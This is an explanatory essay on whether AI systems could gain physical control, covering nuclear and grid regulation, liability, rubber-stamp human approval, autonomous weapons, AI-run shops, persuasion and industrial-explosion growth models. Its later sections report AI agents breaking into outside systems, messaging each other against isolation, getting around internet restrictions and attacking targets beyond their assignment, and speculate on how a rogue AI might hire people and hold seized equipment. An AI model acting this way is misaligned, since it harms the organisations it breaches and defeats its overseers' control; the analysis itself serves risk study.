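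The paper sets no requirements and isn't official guidance, and one country's approval doesn't bind the others. In the US, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. Its website, updated in November 2026, now calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order, but the review also covers ordinary machine learning. According to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), NRC specialist Matt Dennis said it would be harder to verify whether people can explain an AI system's outputs. Nuclear Engineering International describes more practical gaps. Many guides assume that people carry out periodic tests, and some explain how to keep a control room fit for people to work in, which would matter less in a plant that ran itself.

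British regulators have been practising on less dangerous uses of AI. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2026) reported on a project in which regulators and industry worked out how to assess two AI applications before wider use. Both applications analysed images or video for purposes such as inspection. An ONR project also paid the consultancy Adelard to write parts of a mock safety case. These exercises should make later approvals faster, but they haven't shown regulators or companies what evidence would justify letting AI run a reactor.

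### Who pays if the controller fails?

A new EU directive on product liability covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning. A manufacturer can remain liable for faults that appear after the sale if it still controls the software, for example through updates.

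That helps an injured member of the public more than it helps the grid company. The directive covers harm to individuals and their private property, so the company has to recover its own losses through its contract with the supplier. Software suppliers usually cap how much they will pay. If the cap is €500,000 and the blackout costs the company €10 million, the company bears the other €9.5 million.

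Continued learning makes disputes over blame more likely. The supplier wrote the learning algorithm, but the company provided the data and its engineers set the limits. Each could blame the others if the controller learns something dangerous.

Insurance could cover the remaining loss, but insurers base prices on past claims, and a new kind of controller has none. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These may not apply to a controller that only sets voltages, but they probably would apply to a language model that directs the control room. An insurer may agree to cover a slow, limited trial before it will cover a whole grid, so even an operator in a hurry has a reason to start gradually.

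Nuclear operators have an additional reason to be careful, because international conventions generally make them liable for a nuclear accident even if a supplier's product caused it.

### From a limited trial to wider authority

CISA and its partners recommend starting with rough simulations, moving on to realistic tests that include real hardware, and only then testing on the working plant. At our grid company, the AI might spend its first winter making recommendations while engineers still set the voltage. Good results at each step would help justify giving it more control, first of one substation on quiet nights and later of several substations around the clock.

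The company should also decide beforehand when to withdraw the controller. The guidance advises operators to set thresholds for returning the process to non-AI control. Without these thresholds, a manager who has championed the project may explain away each warning sign.

To withdraw control from an AI system, an operator also needs an alternative. After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019, partly because software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The software was conventional and didn't learn. Boeing redesigned it, and American regulators allowed the aircraft to fly again after 20 months. Airlines suffered heavy losses, but they had other aircraft and pilots who could fly them.

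Ten years after handing control to an AI system, a grid company might not be able to withdraw it safely. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. If the company has also dismissed half its control-room engineers, withdrawing the AI could be more dangerous than keeping it. To keep withdrawal possible, the company would have to pay people to practise manual control even while the AI worked well, an expense that will look wasteful in years when their skills aren't needed.

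### When human approval becomes a formality

So far, someone at the company has decided to give the AI more authority at each step, but authority can also pass to a system without any such decision. Suppose an engineer has to approve each adjustment a controller proposes, and it proposes 200 per shift. If one in 2,000 is dangerous, the engineer sees a dangerous one about every ten shifts. After several uneventful weeks, the engineer may approve proposals after only a glance, while still formally making every decision.

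Managers could then mistake an acceptance rate of 99.9% in the approval records for evidence that the AI no longer needs supervision. An engineer who approved everything without reading it would have a rate of 100%.

Psychologists have long studied how well people monitor instruments. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of them within half an hour. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. All the students could see the same gauges, but when the aid failed to mention an event, those using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

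More reliable automation can make human supervision worse. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people caught far fewer failures when automation had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver who was supposed to take over when needed. US investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber for not supervising its drivers properly.

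False alarms cause a related problem. Suppose one reading in 1,000 comes from a real fault. If an alarm detects 99% of faults but also goes off for 1% of normal readings, only about one alarm in 11 will be real. An engineer who investigates ten false alarms for every real one has good reason to expect the next one to be false.

Supervision can still be useful. Airline pilots supervise autopilots fairly well, helped by regular simulator training, a second pilot and often some time to react. The grid company could also test its engineers by inserting dangerous proposals that the system would never carry out, much as airport security agencies insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. If the engineers caught 95% of these proposals, managers could place some trust in their approval, but if they caught only 20%, managers would know that they had already handed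 over most of the control.

### Who can authorise an autonomous weapon?

The US Defense Department requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials can waive the approval review when the military need is urgent, and some systems are exempt from it, including those that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles under human supervision.

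Systems that learn are also difficult to certify. Under the directive, if machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the military has to test it again to confirm that it is still safe and works as intended.

A human decision can involve very little judgment when there is almost no time to make it. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen. In 2024, *+972 Magazine* quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had often spent about 20 seconds checking each person an AI system had marked as a suspected militant in Gaza. The Israeli military denied relying on AI in this way and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, the army still required human approval but had lost most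 of its value.

In early 2026, the AI supplier Anthropic tried to limit how the Defense Department used its models. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had been willing to help coordinate drones but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough to run such weapons. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call the designation a concerning example of government control over AI.

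OpenAI announced an agreement with the department almost immediately, and said the agreement also ruled out mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. The dispute therefore gives mixed evidence about whether suppliers can restrain a government. Anthropic's refusal didn't leave the military without AI, but the replacement supplier still felt a need to promise similar limits.

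### Does competition override caution?

A more cautious company can lose business to a less cautious one, and the same may be true of countries. Binder thinks regulation will slow the deployment of AI-run robots but can't stop it. If one American state bans them, factories will open in another. If the US gives them up, China will gain a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from building the robots, and the possible profits would always be tempting.

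This argument works best for goods that can be shipped. A carmaker can move its factory to a country with looser rules and export the cars, but a town can't import its water treatment. A regional grid can't move either, and it often has no local competitor. Its managers can put off using AI for years without losing customers, although their government may eventually press them to adopt it if neighbouring countries use it to get cheaper or more reliable electricity.

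Governments have succeeded in restricting some technologies and failed with others. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that limiting their spread took decades of diplomacy, international inspections and even military confrontation. They think enforcement was possible only because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, a physical material that is hard to obtain. Encryption software requires no such material. The US government restricted its export and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but eventually dropped most of the restrictions.

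Nuclear weapons earn no profit and encryption is easy to copy, so genetically modified crops are a better comparison for robots. They are physical, profitable and legal in many countries. For more than 25 years, the EU has allowed farmers to grow very few of them, while importing large amounts of modified soya from the Americas as animal feed. Production went elsewhere, as Binder would predict, but a rich region still gave up a profitable technology for decades despite other countries' success with it. An automated economy would offer far larger gains, including military ones, so the pressure to adopt it would be much stronger.

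Advanced chips might provide the bottleneck that encryption lacked. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, Samsung and Intel are its main rivals, and all three rely on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, because the methods are well known and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. They seem right about a single dangerous model, which an attacker could run on existing computers. But Binder's automated economy would need manufacturers to supply chips for a vast number of robots and AI workers.

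A few governments could therefore slow such an economy elsewhere for years, until other countries learned to make the chips themselves. It is less clear that they would slow their own, because the countries that control the chip supply are also among those with the most to gain from using it. The United States, for example, restricts chip exports to preserve a lead over China. Governments would still have to agree to slow down, though the bottleneck would make such an agreement easier to enforce.

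### What AI companies did in 2026

The AI companies' own behaviour is a useful test, because they faced strong competition and no law forced them to stop.

In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles Binder's argument, since a company that expects its rivals to continue sees little benefit in stopping alone.

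But the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped some work that summer after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

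The pauses were short and applied mostly to training, so customers could keep using the models already on sale. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run.

Later that month, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Pausing tool use also restricted what the models could do, because a model without tools can't operate other software. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in its new safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

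So competition didn't prevent either company from accepting some delay. An obvious failure had made the danger hard to deny, and continuing could have led to lawsuits, regulation or another embarrassing attack. Neither company has shown that it would stop for a year while a rival overtook it. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to coordinate its pace, which suggests he didn't think Anthropic could slow down much by itself.

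On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures could help a company notice a problem earlier and make it harder for executives to ignore. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that fell behind its competitors could abandon it when a pause would set the company back the most.

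## Could AI systems act physically without being given machines?

An AI system can affect the physical world without being given control of a machine if people carry out its instructions or if it gets into a computer system without permission. Companies have openly tried the first route by letting AI models run small shops. Most of the evidence on unauthorised access comes from tests that went wrong.

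### Shops with an AI manager

In 2025, Anthropic let its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text. Staff from Andon Labs, the company behind the drone tests, restocked the fridge. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claude, so its emails never reached a real supplier.

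The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, passed up an offer of $100 for drinks worth $15, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When an employee questioned its staff discounts, Claude announced a plan to end them, then brought them back within days. Claude could keep notes, but nobody was retraining it on the shop's results.

Newer models and better tools had mostly eliminated the weekly losses by December. Claude could now see what each item had cost, and it had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. But it couldn't make payments, so a person checked every purchase, and people still stacked the shelves and made the deliveries. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) acknowledges that the AI agents needed "a great deal of human support". Some of this support involved stepping in when their dealings with customers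 went wrong. After a vote meant only to choose a name for the AI chief executive, Claude declared that an employee had won the job. It also offered another employee a job guarding the fridge, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage.

Andon Labs went further in April 2026, when it gave a Claude-based agent called Luna a leased shop in San Francisco, $100,000 and a company card. Luna chose the stock, hired the staff and watched the shop through security cameras. In August, Andon Labs dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts on Luna's recommendation, but people did much of the managing. Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own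 rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer.

Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law.

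The two articles give conflicting figures for the shop's losses. Entrepreneur reports $62,000 after four months, while etailment reports just under $40,000 after five. Since the shop took in $20,000 in sales, etailment's figure implies that it spent about $60,000. The AI cost about $20,000, and five months' rent would come to $37,500 at the $7,500 a month reported in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). That leaves almost nothing for stock and wages, so if these figures are right, Andon Labs is probably paying some of the shop's costs separately.

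Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, manages the business and people make the coffee. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona costs at least as much to run as the café takes in.

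The dismissal in San Francisco contradicts the claim by Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, that AI agents are running such businesses without a single human decision-maker. His claim holds up better for recruitment. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. An AI can therefore already do much of the work of hiring people. But in each of these projects, a real company signed the lease, employed the staff and covered the losses. An AI acting without permission would have to find another way to do all three.

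### Paying strangers for single tasks

An AI without a company behind it could still hire people for one errand at a time. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents search for workers and post paid tasks. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. About a third had come through connections meant for software. People can use those connections too, so these tasks weren't necessarily an AI's idea. The count also leaves out any tasks that AIs posted through the ordinary website.

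In its first weeks, RentAHuman attracted many workers but recorded few completed tasks. The tasks typically paid $25 and offered 12,049 places in total, for which the site had received 50,953 applications, or about four for each place. But requesters had marked only 37 tasks as completed, and 35 of those had no worker on record. A reporter for Ars Technica tried the site for two days, which resulted in the article *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent* (2026). One of the founders claims on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page that within two weeks the site reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue, or 4 cents per user.

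The workers also had no reliable way to know who was hiring them. The site's records listed the poster as human for 300 of the 303 tasks, including every task that came through the software connections. Some tasks asked for help with fraud or impersonation. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 tasks with only one false alarm. A marketplace could therefore block many of the obvious abuses. It would be much harder to screen out a harmless-looking errand, such as delivering a parcel, that was part of a harmful plan.

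Hiring people for errands also has limits. A stranger can carry a box across town for $25, but running a power station takes trained people who work together for years and would notice strange instructions. The hired person may do the job badly or not at all, and the AI has to find out which. Lichtenberg reports that in a test for a Fortune conference, another Andon Labs agent recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything in a rush the night before. An agent that makes such mistakes will have trouble supervising dozens of strangers.

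### Can an AI talk people into helping?

An AI without money might try persuasion. In June 2026, researchers from Oxford University, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and other institutions published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), a large study comparing AI and human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a political policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved opinions 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

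The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the models supply. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching when the researchers held it to human speed and length. This suggests that the models won by being fast and well informed rather than by using an irresistible technique.

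AI persuaders in the study also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. But participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus (Clark 2026, *Import AI 462*), and the AI's advantage came to about 11 pence per person. Giving a few more pence to a well-known charity is very different from spending a day on an errand for a stranger, let alone breaking the law. The conversations were also entirely in text, with people who had agreed to take part in a paid study.

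An AI might need only a few helpers, though. If it contacted a million people and one in 10,000 agreed, it would have 100 helpers, but the other 999,900 people could report it.

### What unauthorised AI agents reached in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A METR investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's agents also reached an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

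The UK AI Security Institute has seen similar behaviour in simulations. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers should see this less often because the Institute had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, but the increase suggests that newer models aren't necessarily better at staying within their limits.

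All of these incidents took place on computer systems, and none of the accounts describes an AI taking control of physical equipment. The Institute also tests models on simulated industrial-control networks, but success there wouldn't show that a model could run a working plant against its operators' wishes.

The agents' lack of physical control is only mildly reassuring, because they don't seem to have been looking for it. METR concluded that the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the test would be scored. An agent trying to stop a pump might choose different targets.

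### From brief access to lasting control

A few minutes of access can be enough to do serious damage. In December 2015, human hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Utility workers restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand, and the hackers didn't gain a power grid they could use.

To keep control, an intruder has to avoid detection or make itself hard to remove. The Hugging Face attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. People in a factory might notice an intrusion sooner, because they could see a machine moving unexpectedly. But slow sabotage can look like ordinary wear. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant before staff there understood the cause.

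Once operators know about an intruder, they can disconnect the equipment from the network, run it by hand or cut its power. This is easy with a robot arm but much harder with a regional grid whose staff depend on automation. Disconnecting the equipment also doesn't stop any copies of the AI that are running elsewhere.

Even if nobody intervened, the machines would need repairs. At the phone-packing fleet's fault rate, fewer than half the robots would still be working after a day without repairs, and software can't fix a broken joint. The Drayton Valley water plant would still need chemicals and someone to clean its sensors. An AI that seized the plant would therefore depend on many of the same people the town does.

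### How long would an AI need people?

Some people think a capable AI could rely on human labour at first, until it had enough machines. In *Import AI 480*, Clark imagines a rogue AI, running on stolen computing power, that pays people to follow its live instructions while wearing gloves fitted with touch and motion sensors. The gloves would record how their hands moved, so the AI would get both physical work and training data without owning a robot. Clark makes clear that this is speculation, but Meta has already built suitable gloves to collect data on how people handle objects.

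Current models would struggle to give the live instructions. Clark also describes Realtime-Bench, a set of games and web tasks in which a late action can mean failure. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 36% of them in real time. When the researchers paused the clock while models were thinking, some models' success rates rose to between 70% and 80%. An AI could avoid the problem by giving people written instructions for slower jobs, as Luna does to manage its shop.

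Others see the need for human labour as a lasting limit on what AI could do against people's wishes. In an interview that Clark summarises, METR's Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could maintain and expand its own factories, mines and robots without human labour. Cotra thinks it could happen within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

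Much of their disagreement is about skills that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that either companies will already have trained AI in those skills, because automating the work is profitable, or AI will have become very good at learning by experiment. The first possibility depends on chipmakers agreeing to share their most valuable knowledge, and the second on a way of learning that nobody has yet demonstrated.

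Lee's example also shows that the people who are hardest to replace would have the most power to refuse. If one person turns down a $25 errand, three other applicants may be waiting, but an AI that needed new chips couldn't easily replace the engineers who make them. Those engineers would have to realise what they were supporting, though, and enough of them would have to stop work together. If AI already ran much of the economy with official approval, a strike could also cut off their own wages and electricity. Their power to refuse would shrink as robots took over more of their work. Cotra would therefore watch how fast robotic hands improve and factories produce humanoids, while Lee would focus on what the robots cost and how easily someone can repair them.

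## How fast could AI-run industry grow?

If Cotra is right, AI systems will one day be able to keep factories, mines and robots running without human labour. They could then use those machines to build more machines. If physical output accelerated as a result, that would be an industrial explosion.

The supply of workers currently limits how fast industry can expand. A toolmaker that doubles its lathes needs twice as many people to run them, and it can't manufacture workers. Binder points out that Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, while most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do the work, each new machine could come with its own operator, and its owner would have a reason to invest far more of the output in new machines.

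The speed of growth matters for catastrophic risk because military power depends on industry. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as an otherwise equal rival. Faster growth would also give an AI system trying to seize power the machines it needed sooner.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides the growth of AI-run industry into three stages. At first, people still do the physical work but AI directs them, for example by watching through their phone cameras and giving advice as they work. Robots and other actuators then replace the workers, until a network of automated factories can make all of its own parts, though no single robot has to be able to copy itself. In the last stage, nanotechnology, extremely small machines build almost any structure. Davidson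 and Hadshar call this a rough research note and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

One estimate is that better direction of human workers could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over. The best workers in a firm produce up to twice as much as the average, the best firms produce about three times as much, and the number of manual workers might double as AI took over office jobs. Multiplying these factors gives twelve, rounded down to ten.

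That looks optimistic. In the third part of his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder cites US data in which a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. He attributes only about a third of the variation between plants to things AI could fix, such as poor management. His measure counts machines and materials as well as labour, so it isn't directly comparable with a threefold gap between firms. But ten times as many cars would need roughly ten times as much steel, and the existing furnaces can't produce that much, even with good advice.

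### How soon could a robot pay for another robot?

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar start with an American manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and they assume that AI would make each hour twice as productive:

*$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year*

If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Binder's figure of six weeks assumes a $30,000 robot.

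A doubling time of five months would be realistic only if nobody had to build new factories. The price of a robot today includes a small share of its factory's cost, which the owner might spread over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each year's robots would have to cover the cost of new factories in one year instead of ten, so the factory's share of the price would be ten times as high. With a doubling time of two years, it would be five times as high. Even if the factory accounted for the whole $100,000, the price would then be $500,000, and the robot would earn back $480,000 of that in two years. Factories also take a year or two to build, and building one in a few weeks would be far more expensive and might be impossible. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate to between one and two years.

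They then allow for savings from cheap AI. If half the cost of building a robot now goes to human thinking, such as design and management, these savings could halve the doubling time to about a year or less. They suggest about a year in their main text but end their appendix with "a few years". Either would be much faster than the last doubling of the world's stock of robots, which took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years while demand was high.

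Their other method, to which they give more weight, compares what factories produce with what they are worth. Citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, they give American manufacturing an output of $2.6 billion in 2022 from $5.4 billion of physical capital. They must mean trillions. Binder, who uses the Bureau's data in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, counts about $27 trillion of private plant and equipment in the whole country, and manufacturing can't be only one five-thousandth of that. The slip doesn't affect the result, because only the ratio matters:

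*5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years*

This assumes that everything factories make could become new factories, although much of it is food, medicine and other consumer goods. Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI would cut the time by a factor of two to four.

### Binder's method

Binder replaces these averages with a calculation that follows each industry's purchases. Every five years, the US government surveys businesses about what they buy and from whom. Economists use the resulting input-output tables to work out how much steel and electricity, for example, it takes to make an aircraft.

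To see how such a calculation works, imagine an economy with only steelworks and machine shops. Each machine in a steelworks makes two tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in a machine shop turns two tonnes of steel into two new machines a year, for use in either industry. If 100 machines are split equally, the steelworks make 100 tonnes of steel, which the machine shops turn into 100 new machines. The economy has doubled in a year, and if the owners split the new machines equally, it will double again the next year.

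Now suppose that 80 of the first 100 machines are in steelworks and nobody can move them. The 20 machines in the machine shops can produce only 40 new ones in the first year, however much steel is available. If the owners put all 40 into machine shops, then use the second year's output to give both industries the same number of machines, the economy grows by 40% in the first year and 86% in the second, and doubles in the third.

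Labour can hold this economy back too. If every machine needs a person and there are only 100 people, the second hundred machines will stand idle. Growth can continue if each machine can instead use a robot that costs a fifth as much as the machine. A machine with its robot costs 1.2 times as much as a machine alone, so an economy that builds one robot for each machine grows by 83% a year instead of 100%.

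Binder does the same for about 400 American industries, using the 2017 tables and data on how much equipment each industry has and how quickly it wears out. He looks for the fastest rate at which they could all grow together. The table gives his results for plants that run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency.

| What the calculation allows for | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour, with all output reinvested | 10 months |
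| Also the cost of robots and computers | 10½ months |
| Also more expensive mining and energy | 12 months |
| Also delays in building and delivery | 14 months |
| Also people consuming part of the output | 26 months |

If plants kept their current operating hours, the last figure would be three years. A simpler version of the calculation for 16 rich countries gives an average of 1.3 years with free labour, so the US isn't unusual.

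Binder assumes that AI can already do all mental and physical work. He also assumes that the computing power needed is close to a rough estimate for the human brain, though plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. In his table, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 10½ months to a year and a half. That is still extraordinarily fast, but it doesn't really support the claim in his AI Frontiers essay that such an increase would not significantly affect growth. He acknowledges in reply to a reader that a thousandfold increase in computing costs would matter much more.

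So the calculation helps estimate how fast industry could grow after complete automation, but not when automation will be complete. Binder writes that current systems are not close to doing everything a person can.

### The slower first years

The American economy resembles the example with too many steelworks. It has many houses, shops and restaurants, but machinery makes up only 1.1% of its output, compared with 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly the country could shift to that economy's mix of output without anyone's consumption falling.

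The output of machinery and metals could double within months because the country makes so little of them now. Electricity and other utilities would take longest to double, because they are already a large industry and power stations need a lot of equipment. If people saved half of the economy's output and new equipment took six months to come into use, utilities would take 4.3 years to double. The next doubling would take 2.3 years, because the mix of industries would by then be close to ideal.

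The number of robots would pass 20 million after about four years if all plants ran around the clock. That is more than 500 times the number of humanoids that manufacturers shipped in the first nine months of 2026, though Binder's figure also includes other kinds of robot.

Davidson and Hadshar expect companies to speed up early growth by converting existing factories. That may help with robots, as it did with weapons in wartime, but Binder finds that reusing old buildings and equipment would let utilities double a few months sooner at most. Most of the country's capital is either housing or in use making things people need.

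### How growth could accelerate

If the technology stayed the same, the time industry takes to double would eventually become constant. Growth accelerates if builders learn to make machines with fewer resources as they build more of them. If each robot takes half as much factory time and material, industry can build twice as many with the same resources, and its growth rate doubles.

Davidson and Hadshar looked for evidence in other industries and found large differences between them. For the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of production. For robots, they expect a halving to take between one and five doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of production.

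| Doubling time | Time for three doublings | Total time so far | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 years | 3 years | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.5 years | 4.5 years | 64 times |
| 3 months | 0.75 years | 5.25 years | 512 times |
| 1.5 months | 0.375 years | 5.625 years | 4,096 times |

Each row takes half as long as the one before, so however many rows we add, the total never exceeds

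*3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6 years*

Mathematically, output would become infinite after six years. It would take two years if the growth rate doubled each time output doubled, and ten years if the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings of output. All of these times would be twice as long if output initially took two years to double instead of one.

Growth would have to stop accelerating well before industry reached the limits of its energy supply. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people have built so far. Getting there would take about 30 doublings, by which time the doubling time would have fallen to a few hours if the trend continued. Their most aggressive assumptions produce a doubling time of less than a second. They look to biology for a more believable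 limit. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so they suggest that the shortest possible doubling time for machines might be days or weeks. But these animals don't have to produce their own food, whereas an industrial economy would have to build its own power stations, so the animals are weak evidence about how fast a whole economy could copy itself.

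Construction time would slow the acceleration much earlier. In the third part of his series, Binder explains this with a simplified economy that has only one kind of machine. Its growth rate is

*g = a × e^(−gL)*

where *a* is the value of new machines that each machine makes in a year, as a multiple of its own value, and *L* is the delay before a new machine starts work. If *a* is 1 and *L* is half a year, the economy doubles in about a year. Now make the machines 1,024 times as productive, which is what ten halvings of cost would achieve. Without a delay, the doubling time would fall by the same factor. With the half-year delay, it falls only to about 27 days. To go much faster, the builders would have to shorten the delay itself, and some of it comes from chemistry and physics. Concrete needs time to set, and an advanced chip spends about 90 days in production.

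Binder's own estimate is that an economy that adopts better methods, but no new technology, would double in four to eight months. Automated factories could do without offices and canteens and use cheap machines that wear out quickly, since a machine built to last 30 years would spend nearly all of its life as a tiny part of a much larger economy. Some old methods would become attractive again because workers would no longer be the scarce input. A steel mill from 1947, for example, needed many more workers than a modern one but much less equipment.

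### Tasks that machines can't do

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect much slower growth because of "weak links". Production requires many tasks, so the scarcest one limits total output. If AI follows the pattern of past automation, economic growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Explosive growth begins only when machines take over the last weak links, which wouldn't happen until around 2060 even if the whole economy became like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast.

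A simple formula of this type shows why. Suppose machines do 95% of tasks and people do 5%, and let *m* and *h* be the amounts of machine work and human work compared with today:

*output = 1 ÷ (0.95/m + 0.05/h)*

If human work stays the same, ten times as much machine work raises output 6.9-fold. Output stays below 20 times today's level no matter how much machine work is added. Technologik's argument gives the same limit for a process in which AI does 95% of the work.

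Binder replies that people whose jobs disappear can move to the tasks that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could work on those tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He thinks somebody would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

This depends on whether the people who lost their jobs could do the remaining work. They could probably learn to load supplies, but far fewer could learn to find out why a chip factory is producing faulty wafers. If only one in ten can do the remaining work, the share of the workforce doing it rises from 5% to 14.5%, or 2.9-fold. It also matters whether producers can make up for scarce human work with more machine work, as the formula assumes, or need the two in fixed proportions.

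| People able to do the remaining task | Most that output can grow, in fixed proportions | Most that output can grow, under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as today | No growth | 20-fold |
| 2.9 times as many | 2.9-fold | 58-fold |
| 20 times as many | 20-fold | 400-fold |

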